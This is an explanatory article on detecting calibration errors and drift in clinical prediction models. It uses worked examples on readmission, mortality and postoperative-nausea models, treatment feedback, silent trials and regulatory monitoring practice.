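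Feng and colleagues gave their simulated patients ten characteristics, two of which affected the risk of readmission. They trained a random forest on 5,000 patients and left it unchanged. The monitors followed 4,000 new patients, and each monitor had a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. They checked the totals after every 50 patients and spread the 10% evenly, or about 0.13% per check.

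At patient 500, the true risks suddenly changed. There were twelve settings, which combined three factors:

- The change was 10 or 20 percentage points.
- It affected the risk with a follow-up appointment or the risk without one.
- It applied to all patients, to 40% of them in a group that the monitors were watching, or to 35% of them in a group that only partly overlapped with it.

Among the monitors that corrected for the treatments that predictions prompt, the one for overconfidence consistently detected the change first. Its lead was largest when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither of the monitors for predictive values was always better than the other.

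An uncorrected monitor was erratic. It was the fastest when every patient's risk changed, but partly because the treatments had lowered the apparent positive predictive value as soon as doctors began using the model, before patient 500.

Feng and colleagues set the control limits for all the monitors under the overconfidence criterion, which made the monitors for predictive values more sensitive than they would otherwise have been, yet the overconfidence monitor still performed best. However, the simulated change favoured this monitor. It always moved true risks towards 50%, so that 80% became 70% and 20% became 30%. Predictions that had been right were then overconfident, which is the only error the monitor detects. If every risk had fallen, as in the heart-risk equations, patients with predicted risks below 50% would not have contributed to an alarm. The experiment shows that the criterion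 is quick to detect growing overconfidence, but a hospital that expects its event rate to fall would need a different one.

The overconfidence criterion is also convenient because it uses the model's own predictions as the standard, so a hospital does not have to measure predictive values in each subgroup before launch. Feng and colleagues considered it a reasonable choice for the readmission model, partly for this reason. But without earlier measurements, a rejection does not show whether the model has changed. Feng and colleagues warn that it might mean that performance has decayed, or that "the model was not well-calibrated to begin with", and that a very small subgroup can be enough to cause a rejection. They add that the hospital may first have to recalibrate the model.

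### A rejection with no time in between

Jean Feng and largely the same group of researchers had already produced a clear example of a model that failed such a test before it had time to decay. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023), they used patient records from 2019 to 2022 at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital and trained a random forest to predict death within one year from 31 demographic variables and each patient's diagnosis codes.

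The researchers randomly assigned 250,000 patients to the training data, then tested the model on a random selection of 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 patients. They repeated this 40 times. Because the assignment was random, the test patients came from the same hospital and years as the training patients and were no sicker on average. Treatment, record-keeping and the death rate could not have changed between the two groups.

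The test allowed errors of up to 2.5 percentage points. It checked for underestimated and overestimated risks separately, and it used only the demographic variables to search for badly predicted groups. It found strong evidence that the model underestimated risk in some group, and little evidence that it overestimated risk in any. Its rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of any other method tried. The 40 runs reused one hospital's records, so this rate does not show how common such faults are in other models.

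Age and predicted risk best identified the patients whose risk was underestimated. Feng and colleagues drew separate calibration curves by age and found that these patients were under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that few people under 60 are so likely to die within a year, so the forest had few similar patients to learn from and averaged them with patients at lower risk.

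If the hospital had started using this model in January 2023 and run the same test on its patients a year later, the model would very probably have failed. Staff could reasonably have attributed the failure to something that had changed during the year, such as new treatments or the patients coming to the hospital, but the model would already have been miscalibrated when they started using it.

Newly trained models often have errors of this size for many patients. In simulations for the same study, a logistic regression that wrongly assumed straight-line effects was off by more than 2.5 points for 60% of patients and by more than 7.5 points for 25%. For a random forest, which could in principle have represented the true risks, those shares were 80% and 30%. Nothing changed between training and testing in these simulations either. The readmission simulation also used a random forest, with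 a tolerance of 2 points, so some of its predictions were probably overconfident before patient 500.

*Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the journal article, makes the same argument with a real readmission model from the same hospital instead of the mortality model. With a tolerance of 5 points, the test found that the readmission model overestimated risk for a small group. After predicted risk, the variable that best identified this group was a patient's number of previous contacts with the hospital, which Feng and colleagues regard as a sign of greater medical and social needs.

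### Sorting patients by their expected error

A test for strong calibration has to find a badly predicted group without knowing which group to look for. Feng and colleagues use one set of patients to guess where the errors are and another set to check the guess. To look for underestimated risks, they proceed as follows:

1. Take patients whom the model has not seen and divide them into two parts.
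2. In one part, fit several new models that predict the original model's error (the outcome minus the predicted risk) from each patient's characteristics and predicted risk.
3. Use each of these error models to sort the patients in the other part, from the largest expected underestimate to the smallest.
4. Go down the list and keep a running total. Each patient adds the outcome minus the predicted risk minus the tolerance, multiplied by the expected error.
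5. Take the highest point that the total reaches with any of the error models. Compare it with the highest points in simulated data, in which every true risk exceeds the prediction by exactly the tolerance.

Testing the error model on separate patients protects against a false discovery. The error model will always find some pattern in the patients it was fitted to, but if that pattern is only noise, it will not usefully rank the others.

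Sorting patients with an error model can make miscalibration easier to detect. In an invented example, a model correctly gives 900 of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of death, but gives the other 100 a risk of 45% when their true risk is 60%. It predicts 90 + 45 = 135 deaths, and 150 occur. If the model's risks were right, the number of deaths would have a standard deviation of about 10.3, so the excess of 15 has a z-score of 1.5 and could easily be chance. If the error model sorts the 100 patients to the top of the list, the same excess can be tested among them alone, where the standard deviation is only 5.0 and the z-score is 3.0.

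With a tolerance of 2.5 points and without the multiplication in step 4, the running total rises to 60 − 45 − 2.5 = 12.5 over the first 100 patients. It falls by 22.5 over the next 900, because the number of deaths among them matches the predictions and the tolerance subtracts 0.025 per patient. A plot of the total therefore has an early peak followed by a long decline.

The position of the peak shows how large the badly predicted group is. For the mortality model, the total climbed steeply and then dropped a long way, as it would for a small group with a large error. Feng and colleagues also tested a program that detects toxic online comments. Its total rose steadily, which suggests that miscalibration was widespread.

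They fitted several error models because no single kind works everywhere. A random forest was poor at finding the mistakes of another random forest, presumably because the forest being tested had already used most of the patterns that forests can detect. A flexible logistic regression found them more often, and it was usually the one that identified the group in the mortality data. Each extra error model makes the test only slightly less sensitive.

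Sadatsafavi and Petkau's bridge test also uses a running total, but it sorts patients by predicted risk, so it cannot detect an error that cancels out among patients with the same prediction, such as the men and women who shared a prediction of 15%. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, tests that used only the predicted risk, including a version of Hosmer-Lemeshow, were the least sensitive.

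In the conference version, Feng and colleagues point out that a test without a tolerance can reject a model over errors that don't matter in practice, as the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can in very large samples.

Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, tests strong calibration in a similar way. He fits a second, more flexible model to the original training data plus some additional data. In a separate test set, he subtracts the original prediction from each outcome, keeping the sign of the difference where the second model predicts more than the original and reversing the sign where it predicts less. If the original model is strongly calibrated, these numbers average about zero. He tried the method on 500,000 synthetic Swiss car insurance policies with known true claim rates, and it was good at detecting miscalibrated models.

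Neither Gatti's calculation nor Feng and colleagues' uses the date of an observation. If a hospital shuffled its patients into a random order before running either test, the test would be just as likely to reject. A rejection therefore can't show when an error began.

### Two histories behind 160 events

The same is true of much simpler tests. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 patients a risk of 10%. It expects 200 events, but only 160 occur. If the predictions were right, the number of events would have a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 13.4, so the z-score is

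(160 − 200) / 13.4 = −3.0

A result this far from zero would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The calculation shows only that the predictions are too high for these patients.

To show that the model's calibration changed, the hospital needs results from an earlier group. Suppose it has data on the first 2,000 patients after the model's launch. The table compares three possible results for that group with the 160 events observed later.

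| Events in the first 2,000 patients | z-score of the first group against the model | z-score of the fall from the first group to the later one | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0 | 2.2 | The model was right at first, and then the event rate fell |
| 180 | −1.5 | 1.1 | Unclear |
| 160 | −3.0 | 0.0 | The model was already wrong at launch |

The z-score of 2.2 compares the two event rates, 10% and 8%, directly. The standard error of their difference is √(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)), or 0.9 percentage points. The same 160 events are evidence of decay in the top row but against it in the bottom row.

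In the middle row, the first group had 20 fewer events than expected, and the later group had 20 fewer than the first. Chance could explain either drop of 20, but not the total gap of 40. The hospital therefore knows that its model overestimates risk, but can't tell whether it always did. If staff checked only whether the first group's error was significant, they would conclude that the model was fine at launch and wrongly treat the later failure as proof of decay.

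Even the bottom row does not prove that nothing changed. With 160 events in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the event rate runs from −1.7 to +1.7 percentage points.

It takes more data to show a change than to show an error. The 10% prediction is fixed, whereas the first group's event rate is an estimate with random variation. So the fall from 200 events to 160 has a z-score of 2.2, while the gap between 160 and the model's expected 200 has a z-score of 3.0. With 10,000 patients and 1,000 events in the first group, the z-score for the fall in event rate would be 2.8.

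### An old error that takes a year to show

A monitor usually accumulates data, and this adds a further trap. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of 11%, the true risk is 10%, and neither ever changes. After n patients, the typical z-score is

−0.01 × n / √(n × 0.11 × 0.89) = −0.032 × √n

It reaches −1.96, the usual cut-off for a significant result, after about 3,800 patients. At a hospital with 300 such patients a month, that takes just over a year.

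| Months since launch | Patients | Events expected by the model | Events at the true rate | O:E ratio (95% interval) | Typical z-score | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 99 | 90 | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.11) | −0.96 | 15% |
| 6 | 1,800 | 198 | 180 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.04) | −1.36 | 26% |
| 12 | 3,600 | 396 | 360 | 0.91 (0.82 to 1.00) | −1.92 | 48% |
| 24 | 7,200 | 792 | 720 | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) | −2.71 | 78% |
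| 36 | 10,800 | 1,188 | 1,080 | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.96) | −3.32 | 92% |

The O:E ratio is 0.91 in every row, and only the interval around it gets narrower. This gives a more accurate picture than the test results alone, which would typically show a model passing for a year and then failing. In real data the ratio would fluctuate, especially in the early months, but it would not move steadily in one direction.

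The larger the error, the sooner the test fails. If the model predicted 12% instead of 11%, the z-score would typically reach −1.96 after about 1,000 patients, or three and a half months. If it predicted 10.5%, that would take about 14,000 patients, or four years. A permanent error therefore looks like slow decay if it is small, and like decay soon after launch if it is somewhat larger.

The accumulated test can also give the same result for two different hospitals. Both have 300 patients a month and a model that predicts a risk of 11%, so they expect 33 events a month. Hospital A has 30 events every month. Hospital B has 33 a month for ten months, then 20 a month for the next three. After 13 months, each has had 390 events compared with 429 expected, and the z-score is −2.0 in both.

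One remedy is to test each month or quarter separately. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) recommends this for following drift with a Hosmer-Lemeshow type of test, because a statistic that accumulates from launch measures calibration over the whole period. The z-score for the last three months alone is −4.2 at hospital B but only −1.0 at hospital A, where each earlier quarter also has a z-score of −1.0.

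Separate quarterly counts can also mislead. At hospital A, each quarter has about a 15% chance of rejection, so the chance of at least one rejection within a year is nearly 50%. If only the fourth quarter fails, it will look as though something changed that quarter, even though the difference was due to chance.

Repeated testing also raises false alarms about calibrated models. In the same paper's simulations, ten tests at the 5% level rejected a calibrated model 21% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests, for a level of 0.5% each, reduced this to 3%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that anyone who tests a stable model daily at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. A third possible explanation for a failed test is therefore that the model was calibrated all along.

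Even when there was a change, the date of an alarm is a poor guide to when it began. Farran's monitor reacts only to changes, so it avoids mistaking the constant error at hospital A for decay. But in his experiments with simulated data, it raised the alarm an average of 77 observations after a sudden change that affected all the data, and 1,919 observations after the start of a change that spread from one part of the data. At 300 patients a month, those delays would be about a week and more than six months.

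### Checking the model before the monitor starts

If a hospital checks a model's calibration before monitoring it, a later alarm is much more likely to mean that something has changed. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) test the model and recalibrate it if necessary before starting a CUSUM chart of the recalibrated predictions.

They demonstrated the difference on a neural network that distinguishes photographs of vehicles from those of animals. The network's raw scores were far too extreme. By their recalibration formula, a score of 99% for "vehicle" corresponded to a probability of about 66%. When they charted the raw scores, the total rose rapidly from the beginning. Anyone who had started the chart some time after launch, without testing the network first, could have mistaken the rise for a recent failure.

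In a second experiment, Franck and colleagues produced a genuine loss of calibration. They left pictures of birds and aeroplanes out of both the training and the recalibration, then introduced them at time 3,501 of the monitoring period. This time the predictions had been calibrated for the earlier pictures, so an alarm after that point would be evidence of a change. They advise users to ask experts after an alarm what might have changed, such as the conditions of use or the kinds of object in the pictures, and not simply to recalibrate again.

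The initial check cannot find every error, though. If a hospital used 1,000 patients before launch to test the model that predicts 11% when the true risk is 10%, the test would have only a 16% chance of rejecting it. In the other 84% of cases, the hospital would record a pass, and the monitor would raise its alarm a year or so later about an error that the first test had missed.

Recalibration does not remove this risk either, because the new probabilities are estimated from a limited number of patients. If a hospital sets the average risk from 1,000 patients with a true event rate of 10%, the standard error of that average is 0.95 percentage points, so an error of about one point is common immediately after recalibration. At 300 patients a month, an error of that size takes a year to become statistically significant. The hospital could therefore see its corrected model pass every test for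 a year, then fail one, and wrongly conclude that the model had decayed, when the error dated from the recalibration and only became detectable as more patients arrived.

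## A nausea model tested for change instead of correctness

The monitors in the previous section compared outcomes with the model's predictions, so an alarm could mean that the model had got worse or that it had never been right. A monitor can instead compare outcomes with the model's earlier record at the same hospital. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) designed such a monitor in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* and tried it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery.

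The two kinds of monitor test different null hypotheses, which are the claims a test assumes until the data contradict them. For a test of correctness, the null is that the calibration curve lies on the diagonal, perhaps within a tolerance. For a test of change, the null is that the curve has not changed, even if it was off the diagonal to begin with. Suppose a model gives patients a 20% risk of nausea and 30% of them develop it. The model will fail a test of correctness once enough patients have been observed, but it will pass a test of change as long as the rate stays at 30%.

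### The old curve and the shift

In its simplest form, the monitor assumes a calibration curve with two parts:

log-odds of nausea = (θ₀ + θ₁ × prediction) + (δ₀ + δ₁ × prediction, only after the change)

The θ values describe the model's calibration before any change. If the prediction enters as its log-odds, θ₀ and θ₁ are the joint intercept and the calibration slope from the ADNEX section, and a perfectly calibrated model has θ₀ = 0 and θ₁ = 1. The δ values describe the shift. Under the null hypothesis, both δ values are 0 throughout, and θ can take any value.

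Feng and colleagues also describe a version for hospitals that already know θ, for example because they use the model on the population it came from. If a hospital sets θ to 0 and 1 without checking, the same chart tests correctness, because a model that was always wrong will deviate starting with the first patient. A hospital that uses a model from elsewhere usually has to estimate θ from its own patients.

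### The chart and its moving limit

The monitor is a cumulative-sum chart, like those for the readmission model, but it measures each outcome against the old calibration curve:

1. Collect outcomes for a baseline group and fit θ to them. The method assumes that nothing changes during this period.
2. For each new patient, use the fitted curve to find the risk that patients with this prediction used to have. Subtract that risk from the outcome (1 for nausea, 0 for none).
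3. Add up these differences from every possible starting patient to the present one. Keep a second set of totals in which each difference is multiplied by the prediction, to pick up changes in the slope.
4. For each starting point, add the sizes of the two totals, ignoring their signs. The largest result is the height of the chart.
5. Refit θ with the new patient included and move on. Each patient's expected risk therefore comes only from earlier patients.

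With the model that predicts 20% when the old rate was 30%, the steps look like this:

| Test | Standard | A sick patient adds | A well patient adds | Average step at a true rate of 30% | Average step at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The prediction, 20% | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change | The old rate, 30% | +0.70 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.10 |

The alarm limit changes over time because the mix of predictions does. As with the readmission charts, a computer sets the limit by simulating outcomes for the same patients, but here it simulates them from the old curve. The hospital spreads its allowed chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period. If it allows 10% over 100 checks, the computer sets the first limit so that 0.1% of the simulated series exceed it, discards those series, and sets the next limit so that another 0.1% of the original number exceed it. The simulations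 also account for the error in estimating θ. Even so, the false-alarm rate was above its target when the baseline group was small, and fell to the target as the group grew.

Refitting θ after every patient makes an undetected early change steadily harder to detect, because patients who arrive after the change gradually become part of the standard. Suppose everyone has the same prediction, the baseline group has 200 patients, and the risk rises by 10 percentage points right after them. Against a fixed baseline, the total would grow by 20 over the next 200 patients and by 80 over the next 800. With refitting, it would grow by about 14 and 32.

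### An alarm during the pandemic

The nausea data came from 2,434 patients in a surgical registry at the University of California, San Francisco. Feng and colleagues trained a random forest on operations from January 2018 to May 2019, using variables known before surgery, such as sex, smoking, age, general health and blood tests. They then left the model unchanged. They used the first 200 patients as the baseline, started monitoring in mid-December 2019, and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. They monitored the model only on untreated patients, defined as those who received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs.

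The chart crossed its limit in late 2020. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, dates the start of the shift to about May 2020, when the chart began to climb. A second monitor, which calculates the probability that a change has happened, also raised an alarm in late 2020, but it used the same patients, so it adds little independent evidence. With the chosen limit, about one unchanged model in five would have set off an alarm at some point.

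They suggest three causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection with the virus had affected many patients' health. The alarm can't distinguish between these causes. It also doesn't show whether nausea had become more or less common for a given prediction, because the chart ignores the sign of the totals.

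Feng and colleagues also tested a version of the forest that they retrained after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. This monitor raised no alarm, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59 (from 0.59 to 0.63 in the earlier version of the paper). They take this as a sign that monitoring can keep a continually updated model reliable while its ranking improves. The comparison with the locked model is weaker than it looks, because reserving data for retraining meant that the 200 baseline patients took from July 2019 to October 2020 to collect. Monitoring therefore began five months after the May 2020 shift it might have detected.

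Simulations give better evidence about retraining. After a large shift, the alarm came before retraining could correct the model, and retraining delayed the median alarm by only 80 patients. After a smaller shift, retraining had often corrected the model before the monitor had enough data to raise an alarm, and more than half of the runs ended without one.

### Treatments that make a sound model look wrong

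The monitor left out treated patients because treatment changes the outcome that the model predicts. An earlier version of the readmission study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), calls such a treatment an interfering medical intervention when the prediction itself prompts it.

Treating patients in response to a model's predictions can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated from its first day of use. Suppose a model correctly gives 200 patients a 50% risk of nausea and 800 patients a 10% risk, for an expected total of 180 cases. Anaesthetists see the predictions and give all 200 high-risk patients drugs that halve their risk. Nausea then occurs in 50 of these patients and 80 of the others, for a total of 130 cases and an O:E ratio of 0.72. The calibration slope is 0.5, which would normally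 suggest severe overfitting.

Recalibrating the model on these patients would do harm, just as lowering the heart-risk predictions would if statins had caused the fall in events. The high-risk group's predicted risk would drop from 50% to 25%. Anaesthetists who treat patients whose predicted risk is 30% or higher would then stop treating this group, and half of these patients would again be sick.

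This effect occurs in practice with a sepsis system called TREWS, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Its alerts have made doctors more likely to give antibiotics to high-risk patients, which reduced deaths in hospital. The better such a system works, the more it appears to overestimate risk. Doctors' use of TREWS also depended on their earlier experience with it, so the size of this distortion may change over time.

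The nausea study used old records, and no anaesthetist had seen the predictions, so this feedback was absent. But treatment was selective, which creates the same problem for anyone who monitors only untreated patients.

### When untreated patients are enough

A hospital can still observe in untreated patients the outcome that the model was built to predict, but these patients may not be typical. Feng and colleagues prove that the hospital can monitor the model using only these patients, without modelling how doctors choose treatments, if either of two conditions holds.

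The stricter condition, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same prediction, treatment is unrelated to the outcome they would have had without it. This is true, for example, if doctors decide from the prediction alone. It fails if they also use relevant information that the model does not include. Suppose 100 patients have a prediction of 40%, which is right on average. Fifty of them were sick after an earlier operation and have a true risk of 60%, and the other 50 have a risk of 20%. If the anaesthetist asks about earlier operations and treats the first 50, only 20% of the untreated patients will be sick, and the model will seem to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital records the answer, it can restore the condition by monitoring a separate calibration curve for each group.

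The looser condition, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to use information that the model lacks. It requires only that, among patients with the same prediction, the gap in risk between all patients and untreated patients stays constant over time. In the example, the gap is 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points. If everyone's risk then rises by 10 points, the rate among the untreated rises from 20% to 30%, so the monitor measures the shift correctly even though its estimate of the level is wrong. A test of correctness would compare the untreated patients' 20% with the prediction of 40% and reject a sound model.

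This condition fails if doctors change whom they treat. Suppose a drug shortage means that only 25 of the 50 patients with a history of nausea receive treatment. The untreated group now has 50 patients with a 20% risk and 25 with a 60% risk, so its rate is 33%. The monitor records a 13-point rise although nobody's underlying risk has changed. Changes in treatment can also hide a real change in risk. In a simulation where doctors' choices shifted in that direction at the same time as the patients' risks, the monitor's power fell by 30%.

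Either failure could have affected the nausea result. The analysis assumed that treatment was unrelated to the outcome given the prediction, but the anaesthetists had not seen the prediction and must have decided whom to treat on other grounds. The department also changed its drug practice, which could have altered the gap between treated and untreated patients. The alarm may therefore partly reflect a change in who received drugs.

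Even when one of the conditions holds, the monitor gets little information about patients whom doctors almost always treat. In simulations where the change was largest at high predicted risks, alarms came later the more closely doctors followed the model. When the change affected low and high risks alike, how closely doctors followed the model made little difference, because many low-risk patients remained untreated. A standard alternative, weighting the untreated patients to represent everyone, detected nothing when doctors followed the model closely, even though the researchers supplied the exact probabilities of treatment.

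One remedy is a hold-out group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such groups are hard to set up for models that predict readmission or death, presumably because few hospitals would withhold help from patients they believe are in danger. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a test of whether predictions are altering outcomes, which a hospital could repeat as doctors' habits change.

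### Two tests, four readings

A test for change can't detect a model that was always wrong, as EuroSCORE II in Bogotá seems to have been. A hospital that also runs a test for correctness can read the two together:

| | No change since the baseline | Changed since the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct now** | The model was right and still is. Keep using and monitoring it. | The model was wrong and has become right, perhaps because the event rate moved towards the predictions. Find out what moved, since it may keep moving, and take a new baseline. |
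| **Wrong now** | The model was wrong from the start. Check outcome definitions and differences from the development data, then recalibrate on all the local data. | The model has probably decayed. Find out what changed and when, then recalibrate on data from after the change. |

The lower row requires different data as well as a different explanation. If the error has been constant, data from every patient since the launch can help estimate the correction. If it began in May, including earlier patients would bias the correction towards conditions that no longer exist.

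Unless the alarm was false, the locked nausea model belongs in the right-hand column, but the alarm can't show which row it belongs in. The cells are also harder to tell apart in practice, since a hospital may have too few patients to establish an error or a change.

A method's name doesn't always show whether it tests for change or correctness. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a review by Guan and colleagues, describes a detector under "calibration drift" that raises a flag when the recent calibration error exceeds a set threshold. A model whose error exceeded that threshold from the start would trigger it without having drifted.

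### Measuring the baseline

A silent run, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, is the cleanest way to check a model before doctors use it. The model makes predictions for real patients at the hospital, but nobody involved in their care sees the predictions, so they cannot prompt a treatment. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, data from a silent run also reflect the local case mix and workflow, which the training data may not.

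The size of the run limits everything that follows, because later data can't make the baseline more precise. For a model that gives everyone the same risk, with a true event rate of 10% and 300 patients a month:

| Patients in the baseline | Months | Expected events | 95% margin of error for the event rate | Smallest later change with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | under 1 | 20 | ±4.2 points | 5.9 points |
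| 1,000 | 3 | 100 | ±1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 2,000 | 7 | 200 | ±1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 5,000 | 17 | 500 | ±0.8 points | 1.2 points |

The last column assumes a fixed baseline, a single test at the 5% level and an unlimited number of later patients, so a real monitor would do worse. The nausea study's baseline of 200 patients was small by this standard. If 30% of such patients are sick, a rate estimated from 200 of them has a margin of error of more than six percentage points in each direction.

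*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and reported accuracy, precision, sensitivity and F1 score, none of which measures calibration. A hospital could run a silent trial of that length and still have no calibration baseline for the model's probabilities.

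A longer baseline is more precise but gives drift more time to begin. Suppose the event rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients of a 2,000-patient baseline and 8% for everyone after them. The baseline averages 9%, so the hospital will measure a fall of one percentage point instead of two. If it compares 2,000 later patients with this baseline, the z-score is typically 1.1, whereas a baseline of the same size that stayed at 10% would give 2.2. Comparing the two halves of the baseline, or plotting it by month, can reveal a large drift. If the hospital finds one, it should start the baseline again after the change.

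A silent run can show whether the model is right because the predictions don't affect treatment, but for the same reason it may be a poor baseline for detecting change after launch. Doctors choose treatments without the prediction during the run and with it afterward, so the gap between treated and untreated patients is likely to change on launch day. A monitor that uses the silent run as its baseline could wrongly signal a change in the patients' risks. A hospital that relies on constant selection bias therefore needs a second baseline from untreated patients in the first months of live use. Some of the readmission monitors need a similar phase after launch, a "pre-monitoring study" in which the hospital only learns how doctors respond to the predictions.

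### What regulators and hospitals ask for

Few developers seem to plan for monitoring after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a post-launch surveillance plan. That figure excludes models that hospitals build for themselves. The FDA's list had reached 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

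The FDA's guidelines for medical software emphasise continued evaluation with statistically valid monitoring in real use, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes monitoring central to its framework for managing AI risks. But a developer can monitor a model without measuring its calibration at each hospital when it is introduced there.

Dolin and colleagues propose a formal test for change. Its null hypothesis is that performance has not dropped since launch by more than a tolerance chosen for its clinical importance. The pre-launch data need to come from the hospital that will use the model. If they come from the developer's hospitals, a model that never suited the new hospital will fail the test and appear to have decayed.

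Existing sources of information are a poor substitute. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances up to July 2023, found that for most devices, neither the FDA's summary nor a journal article reported the study's design or timing. The FDA also collects reports of harm in a database called MAUDE, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that many of its entries on AI devices were missing, vague or inaccurate. Even a complete database of single incidents would probably not reveal miscalibration, because detecting it requires counting outcomes over hundreds of patients.

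As of February 2026, hospitals had no formal guidelines to follow for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found large differences in how researchers ran these trials and what they measured. An international project called CANAIRI is drafting guidelines, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

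*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project that used AI to prioritise chest X-rays and started in shadow mode, in line with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting and rules for withdrawing models, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them in routine practice.
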